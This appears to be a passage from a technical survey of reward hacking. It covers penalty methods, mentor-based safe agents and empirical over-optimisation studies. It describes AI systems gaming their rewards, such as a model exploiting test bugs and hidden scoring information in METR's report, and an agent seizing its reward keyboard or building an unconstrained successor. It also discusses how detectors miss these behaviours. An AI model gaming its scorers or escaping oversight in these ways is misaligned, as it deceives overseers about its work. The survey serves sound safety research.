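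For the language model, the chi-squared penalty had a small advantage over KL, and its results were more reliable. A separate model compared responses from the trained and reference models, and it preferred the chi-squared model's responses 52% to 54% of the time across the five runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the chi-squared penalty also beat the reference policy at penalty strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so at only two of the strengths tested, 0.025 and 0.08.

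Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths in these comparisons by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do. The choice matters a good deal. In traffic, the best chi-squared penalty on visited pairs had λ = 0.00004. At half that strength, the median return hardly changed, but some runs did far worse. At a quarter, the median fell to about −54,000, almost as bad as with no penalty.

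The best results in traffic and glucose control also came from λ = 0.2σ, the value the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. Unless the correlation was that high, the guarantee doesn't cover those runs. In glucose control, λ = σ gave a median of −113,300, far below the reference policy's −72,600. This setting should be safe for any positive correlation, because no policy can then score higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective. But the theorem assumes exact optimisation and an exact penalty, and the approximations in training were enough to cause the harm it rules out.

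### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the trusted one. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. Both averages are taken over the new policy's responses. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average but 999 in the chi-squared average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can be almost ineffective because it penalizes rare responses so lightly.

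The problem arises if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays below the limit. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but, rarely, gives a response with an enormous proxy reward.

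For example, suppose the reference policy gives a response with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average reward.

| Threshold t | Probability, reference policy | Probability, new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

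Raising the threshold almost eliminates the KL divergence but makes the chi-squared divergence a thousand times larger. If the tail shrank exponentially instead, with a probability of exp(−t), the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold. A tail that shrinks at least that fast is light, and Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward.

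A chi-squared penalty blocks this route whenever the proxy's variance is finite, because the gain in proxy reward is at most √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, this bound gives no protection. Applying the KL penalty to visited states instead of actions doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to occupancy measures.

If the true reward has light tails, this failure makes training useless more than harmful. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy has nearly the same true return, so people get no benefit from the huge proxy gain, but they lose little. The failure is more dangerous if some rare responses are disastrous. The theorem applies equally to harm, so if the harm is heavy-tailed, a policy can cause a great deal of it on average while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

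Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text from a language model, the larger one's rewards were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also ran an automated search for text that the larger model would overrate. The best result scored only about 1.9 above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This is reassuring about the models they tested, but the search may have missed much worse sequences, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of the length they used.

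Light-tailed errors aren't enough for a guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that true return rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the true reward has no upper limit and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent, and without independence the guarantee can fail. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so average quality hardly rises above 1 however strict the selection becomes.

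Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but this can be a mistake if the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its designers capped the reward for each trade, the agent would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### A chi-squared penalty for human comparisons

Most language models learn from human comparisons, and one common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does so without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty determines the reward. With β as the strength of the penalty, the reward of a response y is

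β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This takes one line of code, which replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Under KL alone, the best policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where R is the largest possible reward. With the chi-squared term, the limit is about 1 + R/β. If R/β is 10, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11, so χPO is much less able to concentrate on a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

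χPO's regret against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. DPO, like plain maximisation, needs data that cover every policy it might choose. Huang and colleagues describe an example where no value of β lets DPO match χPO: a small β leads it to exploit errors, and a large one keeps it too close to the reference policy.

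The theorem assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policies χPO can choose from include the best one under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on one policy's coverage if preferences don't come from a reward, as when people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The best β depends on the coverage coefficient C and on true returns, which are unknown. A designer can set β without them, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C, which makes it ten times as large for a policy with a coefficient of 100.

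Huang et al. and Laidlaw et al. justify the same kind of penalty in different ways. In Huang et al.'s theorem for χPO, the errors come from having too few comparisons, so more data allow a weaker penalty and a smaller regret. In Laidlaw et al., the correlation r describes a proxy that may stay wrong however much data a designer collects. For example, average speed will never perfectly measure commute times.

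### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

A designer can get a stronger guarantee from the same correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Like pessimistic reward learning, their method picks the policy with the highest worst-case true gain. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain is

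r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but it also follows from splitting the true reward T, instead of the proxy U, into rU and a remainder uncorrelated with U. The part of the policy's movement that produces the proxy gain does not affect this remainder. Only the rest of the movement can do harm, and its squared size is χ² minus the square of the proxy gain.

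The next table compares the two bounds for r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25.

| Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

Both bounds are zero at a proxy gain of 0.4, and algebra shows that they always reach zero at the same point, so they certify the same policies as no worse than the reference policy. The new bound guarantees a larger improvement for those policies and limits the possible loss for the others. This can change which policy training selects.

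Allowing every correlated reward may be too cautious, since many of them would be absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore add a version limited to linear rewards, which are weighted sums of known features such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst-case weights also show designers which feature a policy is most likely to sacrifice.

They compared both versions with ORPO in the same simulations. The main method had better worst-case returns than ORPO in traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model training, as expected of a method that optimises for the worst case. Its true returns were competitive with ORPO's but not consistently higher. In a broader test on traffic and the pandemic, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. The main method generally had the highest average return and the lowest variance. The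 version with known features did best at some correlations, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features that designers had left out.

Part of the improvement came from better estimates of where the policy goes. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updated its second network too rarely, so the policy still visited pairs that the reference policy never reached. Training that network more thoroughly improved ORPO's own worst-case returns. But the worst-case figures exclude trajectories that visit such pairs, and Liu and colleagues report the time spent there separately. The correlation places no limit on the true reward of pairs the reference policy never reaches, so the excluded trajectories are the ones where the policy could do the most damage.

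Liu and colleagues also criticise ORPO's use of the true reward to choose its penalty. They instead try several values of r and keep the one that gives the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the language model. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation. If the actual correlation in glucose control were 0.6, a policy trained with r = 0.9 could still perform worse than the reference policy.

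## Keeping the environment general and relying on a mentor

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends on how often a policy visits each state, so it means little if the agent never returns to the same state. A household robot never sees exactly the same kitchen twice, and an action that was safe yesterday may be dangerous today. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others have therefore tried to prove safety with almost no assumptions about the environment. In their setting, anything in the agent's history can affect what happens next, the agent cannot restart, and some mistakes are permanent. Because they assume so little, they promise safety only relative to a mentor, a trusted person or program that can act in the agent's place.

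### Why the agent needs a mentor

Everitt and colleagues assumed an environment without traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and considers agents that eventually learn to act optimally in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent reaches a point after which it has no recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", unable even to destroy itself.

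This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything, since any untested action might lead to something better. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a course could stop exploring. An agent at the bottom of a hole also counts as acting optimally if nothing could get it out, so acting optimally doesn't always mean doing well.

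Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor act. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never asks for help. But these results cover only reward and how often the agent asks for help, so they don't rule out the agent finding a new way to earn reward that people would hate.

### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

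Ebtekar and Cohen designed their agent to avoid such schemes. It comes to believe that it has a lot to lose, much like an employee in golden handcuffs, a pay arrangement that makes leaving expensive.

The agent starts by considering every environment that a program can simulate. It weights them by the usual simplicity prior, based on program length, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more. The true environment gives only rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses.

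Suppose the robot from the earlier example earns 0.6 per step by baking, and its faulty sensor would read 1 in the shower. No mentor has ever entered the shower. One of the robot's world models fits everything it has observed so far but predicts a reward of −L forever after anyone enters the shower. Since nobody has done so, no observation counts against this model. If its weight is 0.001, and all the other models predict a reward of 1 in the shower, the expected reward per step from entering is

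0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L.

With L = 100, this is about 0.90, so the robot would still enter. With L = 10,000, it is about −9, so the robot keeps baking and avoids the shower without knowing anything about the short circuit. Baking comes to look safer, because every cake that isn't followed by −L is evidence against the models in which baking leads to disaster.

At step t, with probability 1/t^(1/3), the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a period of exploration. Otherwise it calculates the discounted average reward per step that it expects from its best plan. If this value is −1 or less, a mentor acts. If not, the agent takes the plan's first action. The threshold matters when something new happens that the agent didn't cause, such as a power cut, and every plan may then look disastrous. The agent calculates its plans as if no mentor would ever take over, so it usually has no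 reason to provoke or prevent a handover.

### What the two theorems promise

The capability theorem bounds how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. At each step, the shortfall is how much more value the mentor would achieve from the agent's current situation than the agent will. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T. This is called sublinear regret because the average per step shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers and never gives a negative reward, and that the mentor has some fixed minimum chance of being chosen whenever exploration starts.

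This regret is measured in observed reward, starting from the current situation. If the agent has already burned down the kitchen, the theorem compares it with a mentor who also starts after the fire.

The safety theorem concerns events. An event is any property of the history up to and including the latest action, and it is decidable if some program can always determine from the history whether it has occurred. Its complexity, K(E), is the length of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

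L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own policy never triggers event E until one of the mentors has done so. A short program for recognising E can be turned into a short program for a world in which E leads to −L forever. That world therefore has a substantial weight, and a large enough L makes the risk unacceptable.

For example, "the robot has just entered the shower" is covered if L is large enough, the robot's records show its location, and no mentor has gone in. "The blender has just woken the neighbour" is not covered if the robot can't observe the neighbour. A mentor who knows when the neighbour is away may often run the blender at night. The robot sees only that running the blender at night has many precedents, so it may do so when the neighbour is home.

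The safety theorem makes no assumption about how observed reward relates to what people want, and it doesn't require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. The designer also doesn't have to define the bad event, as long as L is large enough for the event's complexity. This guarantee is considerably more general than any other described so far, but it limits only which events the agent can be the first to cause.

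### An earlier pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the agent from which this idea developed. That agent does not use the artificial penalty of −L. It ranks its world models by current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. This resembles pessimism over reward models, but each model describes the whole environment.

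To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It asks for help if the mentor's predicted value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Let μ be the true environment, and μ_E a copy of it in which all rewards are zero once event E has occurred. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays the same. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent keeps, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes E before its mentor does is at least

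1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial weight of the true environment. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which could make w much larger.

The newer guarantee doesn't depend on w and holds with certainty for a large enough L. It also gives a rate for the agent's regret, whereas Cohen and Hutter prove only that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. But the older agent can in principle run on a computer, because it considers only environments within chosen limits on computing time and memory. Its safety theorem therefore covers only events that a program can recognise within similar limits.

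Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose people in Oxford type in an agent's rewards. One world model predicts that reward depends on how satisfied they are, and another that it depends only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would give this plan a low value, because the first model predicts that the people would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter call this a plausible motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

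### Why a learned imitation is not enough

A simpler method is to train a model to predict what the mentor would do, then apply the usual KL penalty for departing from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail to provide similar protection even if the mentor is perfectly safe, because the model has to guess what the mentor would do in unfamiliar situations.

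When a simple event happens for the first time, an ideal Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to the mentor responding by starting to maximise the agent's reward, since this behaviour also has a short description. An agent that responds this way therefore incurs only a small KL penalty over its whole life, roughly the combined length of the programs that describe the event, the reward and one further number. So the agent could behave normally until such an event occurs and then do almost anything that maximises its reward.

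More training data makes little difference. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. They report that the agent exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, and that the results were bad but not catastrophic.

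The Golden Handcuffs agent relies on the same open-mindedness. It avoids a strange action when it is uncertain whether the action would lead to −L. Uncertainty about what a mentor would do has the opposite effect, because it makes the action look permissible.

### Does this escape the trade-off?

Neither theorem limits regret under the true reward. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. They prove that, for any β, their pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Suppose the designer has swapped the rewards, and people actually value tails at 1 and heads at 1/2. The mentor's average true reward is 0.75. If the agent chooses heads 80% of the time, its average true reward is 0.60, even though the mentor also chooses heads regularly. As in the No Free Lunch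 theorem, any improvement on the mentor when the reward is right becomes a loss when the reward is reversed.

Generality about the environment also has a cost in usefulness. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem has a more general form, which says that the agent's own policy can trigger the nth occurrence of an event only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C).

If L is a thousand times the minimum needed to protect against an event, the mentors must trigger the event about 36 times before the agent can. This extra caution may be welcome for dangerous events, but the formula also applies to the trivial event "the agent has taken an action", which occurs for the nth time at step n. A large L therefore prevents the agent's own policy from acting during the early steps. The next table shows how long this lasts if the designer chooses the smallest L that the theorem allows for a given bad event.

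| Extra bits needed to describe the bad event, compared with the trivial one | Steps before the agent's own policy can act |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 6,500 |
| 30 | About 2.4 million |
| 40 | About 1.2 billion |

Forty bits is about five characters of ordinary text, and a program that recognises a real catastrophe would probably be much longer. The agent may still behave safely with a smaller L, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

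Exploration also requires a lot of help from mentors. With γ = 0.99, they would explore about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. The regret bound also grows with L². With L = 1,000, one mentor and an initial weight of one half for the true environment, it is uninformative until after more than 10²⁰ steps. These figures make the method seem much less like a way to avoid the trade-off, even though the mentors' share of the work eventually approaches zero.

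In a forum post with the same title as the 2020 paper, Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah comments that a β high enough for safety might make the agent always defer to its mentor. The theorem rules this out in the limit, but it gives no rate of convergence, so the agent could keep deferring for so long that Shah's objection holds in practice. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful, because they think people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these.

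The Golden Handcuffs agent still couldn't make some improvements on the mentor. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so if a better result involves a simple event that no mentor can cause, the agent can't be the first to cause it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification could establish that they are safe.

The mentors have to be safe in situations they wouldn't have chosen. A careful driver who never crashes when driving alone may be unable to prevent a crash after taking over from an agent in heavy traffic. The theorem still holds if the driver's action triggers that crash. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions, and that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs,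 which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Nobody can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because no program can compute its beliefs exactly. Even the older agent's planning algorithm works through every possible future up to its planning horizon. With two actions, two rewards, no other observations, a γ of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and the algorithm must work through about 10²⁷⁶ futures.

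Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate this kind of reasoning. For the older agent, michaelcohen imagines an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but under which the agent's plan looks bad. The proofs rely on the agent giving enough weight to every simple model in which a new event leads to disaster. If the adversary misses one of these models, the agent may go ahead with a plan it would have rejected had it considered that model.

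## Whether the worst case is the right standard

The guarantees described so far hold for every true reward that their assumptions allow, but achieving them lowers performance. Early stopping often lost a good deal of true reward, and the Golden Handcuffs agent may have to leave the work to its mentors for a very long time. These losses are worth accepting if trained systems tend to end up near the worst case, but not if they almost never do.

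Researchers disagree about whether the worst case is the right standard. Some expect a capable agent to seek out any errors in its reward, so they are not reassured by high average accuracy. Others think that neural networks trained on ordinary feedback rarely learn the kind of reward constructed in the proofs.

### Searching over policies and searching over errors

*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues for the first view under generous assumptions. It assumes that people have a perfect reward signal that costs too much to use for all of training, so they fit a reward model to it and keep updating the model as the agent learns. The agent can plan, so it can find a route to high reward without trying it first. It might obtain the reward model's weights, calculate which states score highest, and work out how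 to reach them. Similarly, when researchers adjust an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result doesn't look like a dog. Updating the reward model won't help if the plan does its damage the first time the agent carries it out.

The same post also sets out the opposite view. More powerful reward models may become more robust, or the outcomes they rate highest may still be very good, even if they aren't the best available. The post's author expects the problem to be serious but would not be shocked to be wrong.

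A strong agent searching over policies will find one with close to the highest proxy return, so a theorem can realistically assume this. A worst-case theorem also takes a maximum over reward errors, which means it assumes the most damaging errors that its conditions permit, but the agent's strength does not determine which errors the reward model contains.

In the earlier best-of-N example, a single overrated response produced a mean squared error of 0.0001, and sampling 100,000 responses brought the true reward down to 0. Independent random noise on every response, with a standard deviation of 0.01, would produce the same mean squared error. But the same search would then give a true reward of 0.90, because the noise is far too small to hide the gap between the good responses, at 0.9, and the others. These two reward models can't be told apart by their average accuracy, so the dispute is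 about which one training is more likely to produce.

A commenter on another online post, *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, suggests that the truth is closer to the first. The commenter thinks it unrealistic to assume that the error is small everywhere, because it will be very large in a few cases, such as when an agent takes control of its reward. It might be more realistic to assume that the error is small on average over plans that people would think of, but a maximiser may well choose a plan for which the error is large.

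*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. In reward learning, one reason is that optimisers select for errors. Another is that nobody can say how probable each possible error is, and a bound that holds for all of them avoids having to guess. A comment under that post adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one. This ease is a good reason to begin with worst-case theorems, but it is not evidence that real reward models resemble those in the proofs.

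### How often true return falls in small experiments

In the broadest count, Karwowski and colleagues looked for a fall in true return in 30,400 small simulated cases and found one in 19.3% of them. Their environments were square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, smaller grids with a cliff, branching trees, and randomly generated MDPs with up to 512 states. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99.

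For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. In most of them, states that ended the episode had rewards between 0 and 1, and all others had rewards between −1 and 0. They set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero, then treated the first function, R₀, as the true reward and blended it with the second, R₁, to make ten proxies of the form

(1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward, and a t near 1 gives one mostly unrelated to it. The researchers trained policies on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation and counted the cases where the true return peaked and then declined.

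Almost all of these proxies must have been hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because a random blend hardly ever ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Yet more than four in five caused no fall, which fits the complaint that hackability is too strict a test. The 19.3% figure depends on how many grids, trees and values of t went into the mixture, and it includes falls of any size. The proxies also weren't fitted to feedback, so the experiment can't show what errors a trained network makes.

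In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used fewer but more realistic proxies. They wrote nine by hand for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They then trained policy networks on these proxies, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others left out a goal, replaced it with a different measure, or measured the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

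| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True return fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different or missing measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues chose the proxies in order to study reward hacking, so five falls in nine is not a rate for proxies in general. The count also depends on debatable decisions. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Many patients would not call that a failure. On the other hand, one Riverraid proxy counts as harmless in the table because larger networks did no worse on it, although longer training on it lowered the true return.

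The sudden falls are more worrying than the count. When the proxy was average traffic speed, small networks learned to merge onto the highway with little disruption, and only larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. A designer who had measured how often small networks hacked the proxy would have found no cases and had no warning that larger ones would do so. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors performed close to or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

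They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, and found that hacking can occur even when it is high. The correlation was positive in every environment they tested except the one with average speed as its proxy. It was usually lower under the trained policy than early in training, but still high. This agrees with the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a positive correlation protects against hacking only if something also limits how far the policy moves.

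### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements for language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores the gold model gave.

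Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The gain in gold score followed the formulas

best-of-N: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α mainly reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at N ≈ 150 and disappears only when N reaches about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000.

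Larger reward models had higher peaks, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size, except that one value of α fit all sizes under reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Policy size had a surprisingly small effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result differs from the traffic simulation, where only larger networks found the damaging behaviour.

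The fall in gold score reveals something about the errors themselves. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward is also normal, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score x is

average + (x − average) · V / (V + V_noise),

where V and V_noise are the variances of the true reward and the noise, and the noise averages zero. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 of a point of true reward, however high the score. Noise of this kind makes the proxy too optimistic, but it can never make the true reward fall. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism is at work. A designer therefore can't dismiss the worst-case theorems by assuming that reward errors are harmless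 noise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for DPO and related methods. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Collecting new feedback during training helps to some extent. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less.

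### Measurements from 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, its average gain is at most

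σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow about as fast as log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the N at which best-of-N had the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). A formula based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and one proportional to √M fitted much worse (0.803). The pattern held when they replaced the noiseless labels with random choices,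 which changed about a third of the labels.

This gives some support to average-case analysis, because a simple model with no adversary predicts how much designers can gain. But that prediction covers the best point on the curve, not the damage from going past it. In the theory, the ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never does harm on average. The same is true of Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent, which still lost almost everything in its worst case.

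Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide better evidence for the other side in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, treating the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge as correct. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every model size. But story-writing models trained with the verdict-only judges reached better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

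For judges and writers with 4 billion parameters, the gold rating of the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. A second writer, trained by the same kind of judge without special training, had a lower peak but was rated 542 at the stage when the first writer had fallen to 501, even though its judge agreed with the gold labels only 60% of the time, against 83% for the trained judge.

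Raychev and colleagues point out that the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ranking depends on one gold judge, and a small follow-up with another was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories didn't determine how well it worked once a writer was optimising against it.

### Models that exploit a test's scorer

Recent reports on commercial models describe a related but different problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, the model uncovered hidden information about how METR would score its work. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's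 GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI, in its own documentation, also acknowledges instances of cheating.

METR was trying to measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes people, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

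| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions.)

The flaws here were in the tests, which are usually scored by hand-written programs, like the points system in the boat race. A learned reward model can also have errors that arise in training. METR also measured a finished model, whereas the over-optimisation experiments follow a policy as a reward model trains it. The report therefore gives little evidence about how often learned reward models have exploitable errors, or how bad those errors are.

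It is relevant to the agent's side of the argument. A model that looks for hidden information about its scorer during a task is searching for flaws much as the Alignment Forum post predicts, though earlier training may have taught it where to look. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

Reports like this are also ambiguous evidence about frequency, because a low observed rate can mean either that hacking is rare or that nobody is catching it. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if future models appear to misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, since the models may have learned to avoid detection.

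### What would settle the dispute

Evidence about how often failures occur can't refute a worst-case theorem, which is only a claim about what follows from its assumptions. Karwowski and colleagues' 19.3%, the five proxies in nine, and METR's report are all evidence of this kind. Other findings help to show which theorems apply. The falling gold scores rule out independent normal errors as a full explanation, and the results from Raychev and colleagues' judges show that a small average error on fixed data isn't enough. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, so their theorem about enormous rewards may not apply to those models. Even where it applies, they note that the disastrous policies are only one family among many with high proxy reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

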